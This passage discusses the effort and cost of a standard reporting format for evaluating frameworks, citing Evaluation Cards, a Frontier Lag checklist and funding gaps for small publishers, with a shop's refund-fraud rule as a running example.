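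The main concern for small publishers, such as a researcher who offers a framework free of charge, is how much work the format takes. It takes little, because it requires no new tests and "not tested" is an acceptable answer. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. *Evaluation Cards* accepts incomplete entries, on the grounds that a partly completed record is still useful for comparison. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a seven-field checklist that the committees behind existing reporting guidelines could add with little effort. A small publisher that can run only one test could follow the French national AI evaluation institute's advice, which UK AISI summarises, and start with what is relevant to a decision. For the shop's framework, that might mean testing whether staff reject fake requests first and improving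 a crosswalk later.

Even a simple form takes effort to keep up to date, and *Evaluation Cards* reports that evaluators have not widely adopted forms they have to complete by hand. The paper's alternative fills in records automatically from published sources, but it cannot recover information that nobody has published. For the typical benchmark, it completed about a tenth of the fields.

The format doesn't make the tests affordable either. A large company could pay for attack tests and a production trial and report passes throughout, while a better framework from a single researcher showed "not tested" in almost every row. Buyers would be right to have less confidence in the untested framework, but they might wrongly conclude that it was worse. Public funding for independent tests of widely used free frameworks would help, and so would adopters sharing their own results. The shop, for example,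 could send the publisher its refund figures, including those from months when the rule didn't work.
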